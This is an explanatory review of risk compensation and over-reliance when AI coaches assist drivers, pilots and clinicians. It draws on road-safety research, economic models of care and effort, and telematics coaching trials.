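# Risk compensation when AI coaches drivers, pilots and clinicians

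## What are risk compensation and handed-off vigilance?

Risk compensation happens when people take more risk because they feel better protected. The idea comes from road safety research, where economists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s over how much drivers offset the benefit of seat belts and better brakes by driving faster or less carefully. The same question now arises with AI coaches, which are systems designed to make a person's work safer by scoring, warning, advising or assisting them.

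A delivery driver's van might have an alarm that sounds when it is about to hit the vehicle ahead. When running late on a motorway, the driver might go 10 km/h faster than usual and leave a shorter gap, trusting the alarm to sound in time. A radiologist might spend less time on a chest scan that software has already marked as normal than on one nobody has read.

The driver has accepted more risk in return for a shorter journey, and could probably admit it. The radiologist never chose to take a risk with the patient's health, but now relies on the software for part of the looking, perhaps without noticing. This is handed-off vigilance, where vigilance means sustained watching for rare events that need a response. Both habits reduce the safety gain, but they probably need different remedies. Rewards and penalties can change a trade that someone makes knowingly, but are much less effective on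 someone who believes they are still looking.

### The terms and how they differ

Risk compensation is the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions, as James Hedlund put it in a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention in 2000. This doesn't necessarily leave them in more danger than before. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes a driver who receives a safer car and trades some of the added safety for speed. That driver is probably still safer than in the old car, but by less than the engineers predicted.

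The size of the shortfall is the offset, the share of the expected safety gain lost through changed behaviour:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ reduction expected had behaviour stayed the same)

Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 25 percent, but deaths fall by only 15 percent. The offset is 1 − 15/25, or 0.4. An offset of 1 means the device didn't reduce deaths at all, and an offset above 1 means it did harm. A negative offset means people became more careful and deaths fell by more than expected. The formula is weak because nobody observes the expected reduction. If the engineers overestimated it, the offset can be positive even though no one changed how they drove.

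Behavioural adaptation, the wider term, covers any change in behaviour, good or bad, that follows a safety measure and was not its purpose. For example, some drivers start to signal every lane change because the lane-departure alarm stays silent while the indicator is on, which makes the road slightly safer. As Vrolix notes, though, researchers mostly use the term for bad changes.

Handed-off vigilance takes two forms. The first, automation complacency, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A pilot who only occasionally looks at the autopilot may be dividing attention sensibly if it is very dependable, but is complacent if it often drops out.

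Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students and software that checks prescriptions, distinguishes errors of omission, where a student overlooks a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where a student accepts a false alert.

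An observer can detect complacency even when the machine makes no mistakes, by recording where people look or which screens they open, but bias shows only when the machine is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, treats the two as overlapping effects of how people allocate attention. The review found both effects in experts as well as novices. It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent bias, which suggests that reminding staff to stay alert may not work.

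According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally worked well, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. The article adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, as in the radiologist's case above.

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with help. It develops more slowly than the other responses. For example, a physician who has relied for years on software to rank possible diagnoses may struggle on a night when the software is down. The other responses occur while the aid is running, but deskilling becomes apparent when it is off, so a hospital that measures only assisted work will not detect it.

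Trainees face a related problem, because they may never acquire the skill. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this "upskilling inhibition". Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls it "never-skilling", and adds "mis-skilling" for when a clinician absorbs the system's errors into later reasoning. These effects have not yet been well measured. Natali and colleagues systematically reviewed 22 articles, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces, and say that systematic evidence on how, when and for whom deskilling occurs is lacking.

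Moral hazard, a term from the economics of insurance, means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. For example, a driver might park carelessly because the insurer will pay for any dent, even though insurance doesn't make a dent less likely. In risk compensation, by contrast, people take less care because they feel that the danger itself has shrunk. With an AI coach, a clinician might show moral hazard by taking less care on the assumption that the software's maker will be held responsible for a missed tumour.

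Risk compensation is a theory about how people manage danger to themselves, so it fits medicine less well than driving or flying. Drivers and pilots are usually in the vehicle when something goes wrong, but a clinician's mistake injures the patient.

### Four kinds of AI coach

AI coaches differ in when they act, and the timing affects what a person can hand over to them. The last column below is a prediction based on how each kind of coach works.

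| Kind of coach | Example | Likely unwanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the act | A weekly driving score | Working to the score |
| Warning during the act | A forward-collision alarm | Risk compensation, then waiting for the alarm |
| Recommendation before a decision | Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan | Automation bias and, over years, deskilling |
| Partial control | Steering and speed control under the driver's supervision | Automation complacency |

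Feedback usually comes from telematics, the recording of driving behaviour with sensors in a vehicle or phone. A score that arrives days after a trip cannot prevent a crash during it, so it gives the driver little protection to rely on. If the score affects pay or reputation, it also gives the driver a reason to avoid risks, so the first effect to expect is more care. But the sensors record proxy measures, such as hard braking, in place of the harm that matters, and a driver can improve these measures without becoming safer. Workplace safety bonuses have a similar flaw. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), a reference entry from the International Labour Organization, strongly supports rewards for accident-free work but acknowledges that they lead people to under-report minor accidents.

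Warnings are better candidates for risk compensation. Vrolix reports that several road safety researchers have proposed that people adapt more to measures they can easily notice, and more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that reduce injuries. A collision alarm meets both conditions because it is loud and is meant to prevent the crash. A driver who compensates can also begin to hand off vigilance, by waiting for the alarm before looking up.

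A recommendation reaches the person before they have made up their mind. The main example is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice or alerts about a particular patient. The clinician may then form their own judgement around the software's answer, or may not form one at all. Greengrass distinguishes handing over part of the reasoning, such as recalling or ranking diagnoses, from handing over the judgement of whether the reasoning is adequate. A clinician who hands over only part of the reasoning can still catch a bad answer, but if they also hand over that judgement, nobody is checking the answer.

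Partial automation changes the driver's job from doing a task to watching a machine do it. At this level, which the engineering body SAE calls Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. The obvious danger is complacency, and much depends on what the driver believes the system can do. *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues, 2016) attributes the harm to an incomplete or inaccurate understanding of the system, and notes that limits a driver seldom meets are hard to notice and learn. Users can learn where a system fails when it fails frequently, but they mostly won't learn this from a system that fails once a year.

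Commercial products often combine these functions. A camera in a truck cab may warn the driver with an alarm and also send the clip to a manager for feedback. When accidents fall in a fleet with such cameras, the total does not show which function reduced them, or whether one partly offset the other's benefit.

### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the researchers Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made a statistical case for this kind of reasoning in 1975. He used US accident data from 1947 to 1972, which covered the years before and after the first federal rules requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices. He used the earlier years to project how many deaths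 to expect after the rules, then compared the projection with the actual number. According to Vrolix, Peltzman found no effect on the highway death rate, but he did find that harm shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents damaging property increased. He argued that safer cars had made fast driving less risky, so people did more of it.

That put the offset at about 1, but the figure has not held up. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies against it in which belts and federal standards substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits "appear to swamp" it. Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt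 Up*, an interview with the university's business school. He stands by the basic theory and says the dispute now is about the size of the response in particular cases. The economist Randall Kroszner similarly says in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that seat belts saved lives, but that more reckless driving and more deaths outside the car cancelled part of the benefit.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), which argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk its members are willing to accept. Risk homeostasis is the claim that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to that level. The ILO Encyclopaedia compares the process to a thermostat, where a slow heater lets the temperature vary for a while but only a new setting changes the average. If Wilde is right, an AI coach brings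 a lasting gain only by changing how much risk people want to take. Researchers still dispute the theory, though many who reject it accept that drivers compensate to some degree.

### Evidence about AI and evidence by analogy

None of this founding work concerned AI. Seat belts and anti-lock brakes give no advice, and many electronic aids that do give advice use no machine learning. In medicine, Greengrass counts a tool as AI-enabled if it uses machine learning or generative AI to produce, rank, explain or adapt its recommendations. The same test can be used to sort the evidence in other occupations.

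Direct evidence about AI comes from studies of clinicians who use image-reading software or language models, drivers who supervise partial automation that recognises the road with trained vision models, and in-cab cameras that use such models to spot phone use or drowsiness. Other studies bear on AI only by analogy, such as those of cockpit weather displays, electronic logs of truck drivers' hours, rule-based prescribing alerts, and older collision alarms that compare a radar reading with a threshold. Telematics studies provide both kinds of evidence, because some telematics scores come from trained models and others count how often a vehicle brakes harder than a set limit.

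How well evidence from tools without AI applies to AI advisers depends on the response being studied. Risk compensation requires only that a person feel safer, and a weather map can make someone feel safer as well as a neural network can. If a pilot flies closer to a storm because the display shows a gap, that is fair evidence of what a pilot with an AI adviser might do.

The older aids are a weaker guide to handed-off vigilance, and they may understate the problem. Pilots can learn to allow for the delay in a weather image, which is always some minutes old, but learned systems have less regular faults. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable model that wrongly predicts low cancer risk, with full confidence, for a kind of case missing from its training data. Generative systems can also produce fluent explanations for wrong answers, and Greengrass warns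 that the clinician then has to verify the explanation too.

Electronic logs are a different kind of analogy. They are relevant because they enforce limits on one measurable quantity, hours at the wheel, without changing the pressure to deliver on time. They don't give drivers warnings or advice, so they provide little evidence about vigilance.

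## Why would people give back the safety a device provides?

Caution takes time and effort. A delivery driver who keeps a long gap on the motorway arrives later, and a radiologist who looks at every scan twice reads fewer scans. Economists explain risk compensation as a trade-off between safety and that time and effort. Once a device has removed part of the danger, a person's own caution prevents fewer accidents than it used to, so the person is less careful.

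### The trade between care and effort

In Peltzman's model, a safety device reduces the risk of "driving intensity", roughly speed and recklessness, so drivers choose more of it. Vrolix points out that the model doesn't predict how much more. A worked example shows what the amount depends on.

A person chooses a level of caution, a, for some period of work. With no caution and no device, the probability of an accident, p, is 5 percent. Each unit of caution cuts p by the same proportion, and a device cuts it by a further share, s:

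p = 0.05 × (1 − s) × e^(−a)

Here e is about 2.718, so one unit of caution cuts the risk by about 63 percent. An accident is a loss of 100 to the person, in the same units as effort. The person chooses the level of caution, a, that minimises the expected loss, 100p, plus the effort of taking care.

Suppose first that the effort of taking care equals a, so each unit of caution is as tiresome as the last. A little more caution reduces the expected loss at a rate of 100p and adds effort at a rate of 1, so the person stops adding caution where 100p = 1, at a risk of 1 percent. This risk does not depend on s, the share of the danger the device removes. The person chooses a caution of 1.61 with no device (s = 0) and 1.10 with a device that removes 40 percent of the danger (s = 0.4), but the risk is 1 percent in both cases, so the offset is 1.

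The person is still better off, because they face the same risk with about a third less effort. But an employer who bought the device to prevent accidents gets faster deliveries instead.

In practice, taking more care probably gets harder the more careful a person already is. Slowing from 110 to 100 km/h on an empty motorway is easy, but slowing from 70 to 60 takes much more patience. If an amount of care a costs a²/2, the next unit costs a, and the person stops where 100p = a, with p the risk. The risk is then 1.33 percent without the device and 1.05 percent with it. The device therefore cuts the risk by 21 percent instead of the 40 percent the engineers expected, an offset of about 48 percent.

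The device is the same in both cases, and the offset fell from complete to about half only because care became more tiresome as the person took more of it. An operator would find it hard to measure how quickly that happens for real drivers or clinicians.

A device that benefits its user can still harm other people. In the second case, the driver's caution falls from 1.33 to 1.05. If the device protects only the people in the car, and a pedestrian's risk depends on the driver's caution in the same way as theirs, the pedestrian's risk rises by about 32 percent. Peltzman reported such a shift in risk from drivers to pedestrians.

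Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, doubts that most drivers weigh time saved against risk. He notes that people amble to their cars after work, so they are unlikely to start weighing a few seconds against the risk of death when they drive. He also argues that a drunk driver doesn't speed up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. But he accepts that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can put a value on time. The model may therefore fit a courier with a quota better than it fits the same person driving to the shops.

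### Why feedback can have the opposite effect

So far we have assumed that the person knows the risk exactly. If they perceive only a fraction b of it, they act on an expected loss of 100bp. If care costs a, they stop adding care when 100bp = 1, so the true risk is 0.01/b. A driver who sees half the danger (b = 0.5) runs a 2 percent risk and believes it is 1 percent. A weekly report on how often they follow too closely might raise b to 1, which would halve the risk. If care costs a²/2 instead, the same correction cuts the risk by about 31 percent.

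A coach and a protective device can have opposite effects on how much care people take. The device makes the work less dangerous, and people respond by taking less care, which offsets some of the safety gain. Accurate feedback from a coach leaves the work as dangerous as before, but people who had underestimated the danger now take more care. Feedback can also increase risk. An anxious driver who sees twice the real danger runs a risk of only 0.5 percent, and accurate feedback would double that risk because the driver would take less care. A run of excellent driving scores might also make a driver less careful.

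People can also misjudge the device. Suppose a collision alarm removes 40 percent of the danger, but the driver believes it removes 60 percent. If the burden of taking care is a, the true risk rises to 1.5 percent, so the driver would have been safer without the alarm. If the burden is a²/2, the risk is about 1.28 percent, barely below the 1.33 percent without the alarm. Klebelsberg (1982), whose model Vrolix summarises, gave the general rule that safety declines when people's sense of safety grows more than their actual safety.

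The model poorly predicts how drivers respond to seat belts. Someone who minimises expected loss should respond the same way to a device that halves the harm from a crash as to one that halves the chance of a crash. Elvik and Vaa, as reported by Vrolix, estimate that a belt cuts front-seat occupants' chance of death by 40 to 50 percent. If death were the only loss drivers considered, and care cost *a*, belted drivers should crash 67 to 100 percent more often. Crashes did not rise by anything close to that, and Evans concludes that belt laws delivered roughly the gain engineers expected, with an offset between −0.2 and 0.1.

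He suggests that death on any one trip is too improbable and abstract to influence how people drive, but a small, likely penalty does. For example, the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the risk of being killed. In the model, people who barely perceive a danger take little care to avoid it, so they have little care to give up when a device reduces the danger. A driving score that costs someone part of a bonus probably works like the fine.

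### Does risk return to a fixed level?

Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis resembles the first case above, in which s dropped out. If each unit of care costs c and an accident costs L, the risk in that case is c/(bL), however much safety a device provides. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists four ways to lower the risk that people accept: make risky behaviour less rewarding or more costly, or make safe behaviour more rewarding or less costly. Each of these changes c or L. The entry also allows for b, comparing people who consistently misjudge danger to a thermometer that always reads too high or too low and so keeps a house away from its set temperature indefinitely. Even on Wilde's theory, then, feedback that corrects a lasting misperception could bring a lasting gain in safety.

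Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden and Iceland, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents dropped sharply at first, then returned to their earlier trend once people learned that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The ILO Encyclopaedia also describes a Finnish trial with randomly selected stretches of highway. Engineers put reflector posts along 548 km of road and compared it with 586 km without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark on the stretches with posts, and the accident rate per kilometre didn't fall.

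The best-known test involved taxi drivers in Munich. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance. An analysis of German crash records had predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested Wilde's opposing prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents, because they do not change the risk that drivers accept.

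The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without the brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment matters because risky drivers may choose to buy better brakes, which would make the brakes look dangerous in ordinary insurance records.

According to Vrolix, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

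Measured by the number of accidents, the offset was about 1. Evans was less pessimistic about the early results, because the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented. He concluded that the brakes reduced total harm, but by less than expected. The further year of data weakens his conclusion, since it showed no difference in severity either. But the forecast gain was only 10 to 15 percent, which is small enough for chance to hide in a single fleet, and it applied only to severe crashes. Taxi drivers also have an unusually strong motive to use better brakes to drive faster, because they can fit in more fares.

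Evidence from other drivers is mixed. Sagberg and colleagues, in a study that Vrolix describes, found that Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, against 2.8 seconds for those without. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, measured the speed of passing cars on wet and dry roads and used number plates to identify which had the brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at each site, but the difference was not significant.

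Later work on Peltzman's question also suggests a partial offset. Crandall and Graham extended the US data to 1981 and added factors that Peltzman had left out, such as truck traffic, the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found an offsetting rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but it was far smaller than the number of lives saved inside cars.

William Evans and John Graham (1991) examined seat belt laws in all 50 US states. Deaths among car occupants fell by about 8 percent, close to the engineers' prediction, so they rejected risk homeostasis. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists. Vrolix reports that British researchers found similar rises after their country's 1983 seat belt law but would not rule out other causes.

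If homeostasis held for every safety measure, the offset would always be close to 100 percent. Leonard Evans gathered 24 comparisons of actual and expected changes in safety, and they vary widely. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them, but still had a larger margin before skidding. In a test on private roads, drivers pulled out in front of an approaching car. When their own car could accelerate faster, which would have added 0.50 seconds of safety, they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, an offset of 74 percent. Some measures did harm. A five-year study of 400 pairs of pedestrian crossings found that about twice as many pedestrians per user were hit at painted crossings as at unpainted ones.

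Wilde can reply that his theory concerns the accident rate of a whole population, so fewer accidents in one place may be offset by more in another. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, Wilde, Robertson and Pless debate whether accidents shift in this way when engineers improve a stretch of road. Evans answers with national figures. US deaths per mile travelled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and he argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours would remove a difference of that size. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, accidents per kilometre have fallen, but accidents per head of population show no downward trend once one allows for periods of high unemployment, when people accept less risk.

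That allowance shows why critics call the theory unfalsifiable. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk that people accept, so a defender can always explain a lasting fall in accidents by saying that people now accept less risk. Evans complains that defenders revised the theory after each refutation until it no longer had observable consequences. He grants that drivers might keep some private feeling of safety constant, but says that this would be a different theory and needs a different name.

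Some researchers have tried to test narrower versions of the idea. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, separates what can be observed, people standing closer to someone in a mask, from the supposed inner drive to keep perceived risk steady. It found compensation "at best partial". Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, used a simulation in which people could fully offset a change in danger through their own behaviour. They report support for the theory because people overcompensated on specific driving behaviours, but this support is rather weak, since the theory predicts that people will return to the old level of risk, not go past it.

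On balance, there is good evidence that people compensate to some extent for a safety device, but only weak evidence that they always return to the same level of risk. An operator who installs an AI coach should expect to lose some of the benefit, but can't predict from theory how much.

### When people stop looking

Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways the Munich drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. The economic model, in which people choose how careful to be, doesn't describe this well. The effect of relying on a device to watch for hazards therefore needs a separate calculation, based on which hazards the person and the device each miss.

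*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory worker and an AI assistant that both look for hazards. Alone, the worker catches 80 percent of them and the AI catches 70 percent. If the two miss hazards independently, adding the AI cuts the share missed from 20 percent to 6 percent (20 percent × 30 percent), even though the AI catches fewer hazards than the worker.

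The result depends on the worker catching 80 percent of what the AI misses, the same share they catch of everything else. If the worker starts to rely on the AI, that share falls. The table compares the outcomes, with the offset calculated relative to the expected drop from 20 percent to 6 percent.

| Share of the AI's misses that the person catches | Hazards that both miss | Offset |
|---|---|---|
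| 80 percent (independent checking) | 6 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | 15 percent | 0.64 |
| One third | 20 percent | 1 |
| None | 30 percent | 1.71 |

If the person catches one third of the AI's misses, the AI adds nothing, because the pair miss as many hazards as the person did alone. The person must catch a larger share of a weaker AI's misses. An AI that catches 60 percent of hazards helps only if the person catches more than half of the rest. Once an AI catches as many hazards as the person does alone, over-reliance can't make the pair do worse than that, but it can still remove most of the benefit of having two checkers.

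Radpour also arrives at 15 percent, but in a different way. A tired worker on a night shift catches half of all hazards, and the AI cuts the misses from 50 percent to 15. That is a large improvement if fatigue caused the lapse. If the worker looks less because the AI is there, the fair comparison is with the 20 percent the worker would have missed while alert, and the improvement is only 5 percentage points.

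If someone catches few of the AI's misses, that doesn't prove they have stopped looking. A faint tumour may be hard for both a radiologist and the software to detect, so both might miss it even if the radiologist checked every scan with full attention. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to measure how often radiologists catch those same cases without the software. Only the difference between their unaided and aided performance counts towards the offset.

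These figures hold only if the person acts on every hazard the AI catches. With independent checking, the AI raises the share of hazards caught by 14 percentage points by finding ones the worker would have missed. If the worker dismisses half of those warnings, the pair miss 13 percent of hazards instead of 6. Radpour accepts that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts, but treats false alarms mainly as a nuisance. This probably understates their harm, because frequent false alarms give people a reason to dismiss the true ones.

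The economic model is relevant to attention. The more hazards an AI catches, the fewer are left for a person to find by looking carefully, so looking less can be a sensible use of time. But a person who no longer finds anything gets little evidence about what they are missing. Experiments with pilots and simulated cockpits, covered later, measure how strong this effect is.

### When compensation is likely

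Hedlund reviewed this evidence in 2000 and proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. As Vrolix summarises them, people must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to do so. They may feel the effect physically, as when better brakes make a car easier to stop, or only as a change in how dangerous the job seems. Hedlund treats the conditions as rules of thumb, and someone who meets all four may still not compensate.

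The first condition has good support. Evans found no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change they couldn't see. People may need to notice a change in protection, not just its presence. In a go-kart experiment by Streff and Geller, which Vrolix describes, people who first drove without a seat belt sped up after putting one on. A new employee who has never worked without a collision alarm has no such change to react to.

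In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) mounted an eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants that the headgear was only there for eye tracking. People in the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although it couldn't protect them from anything in the task. If the result carries over to real work, people might take more risk because equipment reminds them of safety, even if they don't believe it protects them. However, this is one laboratory finding, and none of the participants was in danger.

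Applied to the four kinds of AI coach, Hedlund's conditions give these predictions:

| Kind of coach | Noticed? | Effect on the person | Likely motive | Freedom to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after the act | When the score arrives | Little protection, but may make danger more vivid | A better score | High, including behaviour that the sensors don't record |
| Warning during the act | Yes, by design | Feels like a safety net | Saving time | High for speed and following distance |
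| Recommendation before a decision | On every case | Takes over part of the search or the reasoning | Saving time and effort | Depends on whether the clinician must give an opinion first |
| Partial control | Continuously | Takes over most of the physical task | Relief from boredom, or time for something else | High for where the driver looks, unless a camera checks |

A collision alarm meets all four conditions for a courier who is running late. The crash data discussed later are needed to judge whether riskier driving in response to the alarm outweighs its benefit. Feedback meets the conditions only in part, because it adds no protection that the driver could give back.

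According to Elvik (2004), again in Vrolix's account, people are also more likely to adapt to a measure if it has a large engineering effect or targets a danger they already take care over. A radar alarm that makes fog feel safe can make drivers less cautious only if they slowed down in fog to begin with. The most careful employees may therefore lose the most caution when a company installs such an alarm.

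Because the patient bears most of the danger, a clinician in the model has less to lose from an accident and so takes less care, with or without a device. Professional duty and fear of blame raise the clinician's loss again, but they lead to more care only if the clinician realises that the software could be wrong about the patient in front of them.

Employers have the most direct control over the last condition, freedom to change. A speed limiter stops a truck driver from responding to a collision alarm by driving faster, but it doesn't prevent other risky choices. Vrolix cites an expanded list of these by Orr (1982) that includes driving in dangerous weather and driving while tired. A dispatcher can make those choices on the driver's behalf, for example by sending trucks out in snow because they all have collision alarms. The driver's style might then look unchanged in every recording,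 even though the company has given back some of the safety the alarms provide.

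## Does telematics coaching make drivers safer?

A driving score adds almost no protection that a driver could offset by driving faster, so it can only improve safety by changing how people drive. That may not happen if drivers ignore the score, or if they decide after a good one that they can relax.

### How the coaching loop works

Telematics coaching uses an accelerometer to measure how sharply a vehicle brakes, speeds up or turns, and satellite positioning to measure its speed. Software checks these readings against thresholds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, tested a device that recorded hard braking when a car slowed by at least 0.45 g (about 16 km/h every second). It also sounded an alert when the car went faster than 75 mph (about 120 km/h).

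In a vehicle with cameras, crossing a threshold also saves a video clip. A reviewer, or in newer systems a vision model, then checks the clip for things an accelerometer can't detect, such as texting. If only a jolt triggers the camera, it saves no clip of a driver who texts while driving smoothly. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, describe how drivers learn to "drive softer", which triggers the camera less often even if they still use the phone. The vendor in their study adjusted the thresholds from time to time so that supervisors would still have clips to review.

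The next step is usually to score the driving. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2025) describes an insurance app that rates each trip from 0 to 100 on four things: staying off the phone, keeping to speed limits, driving smoothly, and outside circumstances such as rush hour. The trip score is a weighted average of the four, and the insurer chooses the weights, so two insurers could score the same trip differently.

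Finally, the driver gets the result, which may come as a flashing light in the cab within a second or two, a trip score after parking, or a text message at the end of the week. In a company fleet, a supervisor may sit down with the driver and play the clip. Some insurers have started to test messages written by generative AI.

An in-cab light of this sort, unlike a collision alarm, comes on only after the driver has braked hard. Like a score, it gives drivers little protection to rely on.

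### Warning lights, supervisors and parents

Bell and colleagues, most of them at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, tested warning lights and coaching from supervisors in 315 vehicles at two companies between 2012 and 2014. One company delivered goods to convenience stores in box trucks, and the other sent technicians to oil and gas sites in pickups.

The researchers divided the companies' 20 sites into three groups. After a baseline period, one group had lights alone, then lights plus coaching. Another had lights plus coaching first, then lights alone, and a comparison group had neither. All three then had a final period without lights or coaching. The researchers assigned the oil and gas sites to groups at random, but not the trucking sites.

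During the coaching period, supervisors aimed to meet weekly with each driver who had a serious clip. They watched the clip together in private. The vendor's staff had already checked each clip for about 60 behaviours and graded it from 0 to 4. The main outcome was the share of clips graded 3 or 4, which could mean one severe lapse, such as texting, or several lesser ones together. The researchers used one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day and kept the threshold for these clips fixed, so setting off the camera less often did not directly improve a driver's results.

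| Period | Serious clips at coached sites | Serious clips at comparison sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5 percent | 12.6 percent |
| Lights alone, before any coaching | 7.5 percent | 9.8 percent |
| Coaching plus lights | 6.0 percent | 9.8 percent |
| Final period with neither | 4.8 percent | 10.6 percent |

The comparison figure of 9.8 percent covers both middle periods. Serious clips also became rarer at the comparison sites, even though drivers there received only a weekly graph of how the whole site was doing.

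Bell and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of serious clips divided by the number of other clips. A ratio below 1 means the first group improved more from baseline than the group it is compared with. Coaching plus lights had a ratio of 0.61 against lights alone and 0.52 against the comparison sites. Lights alone had a ratio of 0.86 against the comparison sites, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 1.43, so the lights may have helped a lot or done nothing.

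Calculated directly from the raw counts, the ratio against the comparison sites is about 0.72, a smaller benefit for coaching than the published 0.52. The published model allows for repeated clips from the same vehicle, which can change the estimate, but the gap is large enough that an operator should be wary of planning around 0.52.

The lights responded to harsh manoeuvres, but the graders also looked for phone use, seat belt use and rolling stops, which the lights couldn't flag. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might look more effective if the outcome covered only manoeuvres.

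Coaching gives drivers information, but it also lets them know that their boss has seen the clip. The seat belt results suggest that knowing this affects their behavior. The share of clips showing someone unbelted fell from 21 to 14 percent during coaching, while it rose from 31 to 40 percent at the comparison sites. People generally know when they aren't wearing a belt, so they can't have learned much from the video. The researchers couldn't separate the two effects, though, because the coaching meetings were private and they didn't know what rewards or penalties the companies used.

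Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern among teenagers. They recruited 16- and 17-year-olds from Ohio traffic courts and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group had the device with its feedback switched off. The second received alerts, trip summaries and a report every two weeks. The third received the same feedback, and their parents saw the reports and learned how to discuss them without lecturing. The analysis covered 240 teenagers and about 160,000 trips over six months.

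Feedback alone barely changed the rate of risky events, such as hard braking and speeding, with a ratio of 0.98 against the control group. When parents were also trained, the ratio was 0.68, or about a third fewer events per mile. Both groups reduced the share of their distance spent speeding, by 36 percent with feedback alone and 46 percent with parents involved. Yang and colleagues suggest that feedback may shorten a spell of speeding without preventing it, which makes sense because the alert sounds only once the car is already going too fast.

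Giving parents access to the data is probably not enough. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* describes an earlier study by Farmer and colleagues, who monitored 85 newly licensed teenagers near Washington for 24 weeks and posted the results on a website for their parents. The parents seldom visited it, and driving didn't change significantly. In Ohio, the parents had training, reminders and lessons. It isn't clear which of these helped, since the researchers didn't measure how much the families used them.

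### Weekly messages and money

Unlike fleet drivers, whose boss can insist on a meeting, private motorists usually have only an app and the prospect of a cheaper insurance premium. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement across the United States. Most of the researchers were at the University of Pennsylvania, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity, funded the work.

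A phone app first recorded each person's driving for six weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned drivers to one of four groups for 12 weeks. The control group was monitored but received no feedback or payment. A second group received weekly texts about speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and handheld phone use. Drivers in the other two groups worked on one behaviour at a time, chosen by an algorithm in one group and by the driver in the other. Everyone outside the control group could earn up to $100 for driving safely overall.

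The trial had 1,449 drivers in its 12-week intervention period. Compared with the control group, the other three groups reduced speeding by 11 to 13 percent, hard braking by 16 to 21 percent and rapid acceleration by 16 to 25 percent. Drivers with a single goal did not do significantly better than those who received the standard messages. Most of the improvement remained during six more weeks of monitoring after the messages and payments stopped, although some differences in particular behaviours were no longer statistically significant.

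Drivers in the control group also knew that the app was recording them, so the trial measures only what feedback and money add to monitoring. If monitoring alone makes people careful, the whole programme might have a larger effect than the trial measured. All three treated groups had both feedback and a payment, so an insurer can't tell from the trial which of the two worked.

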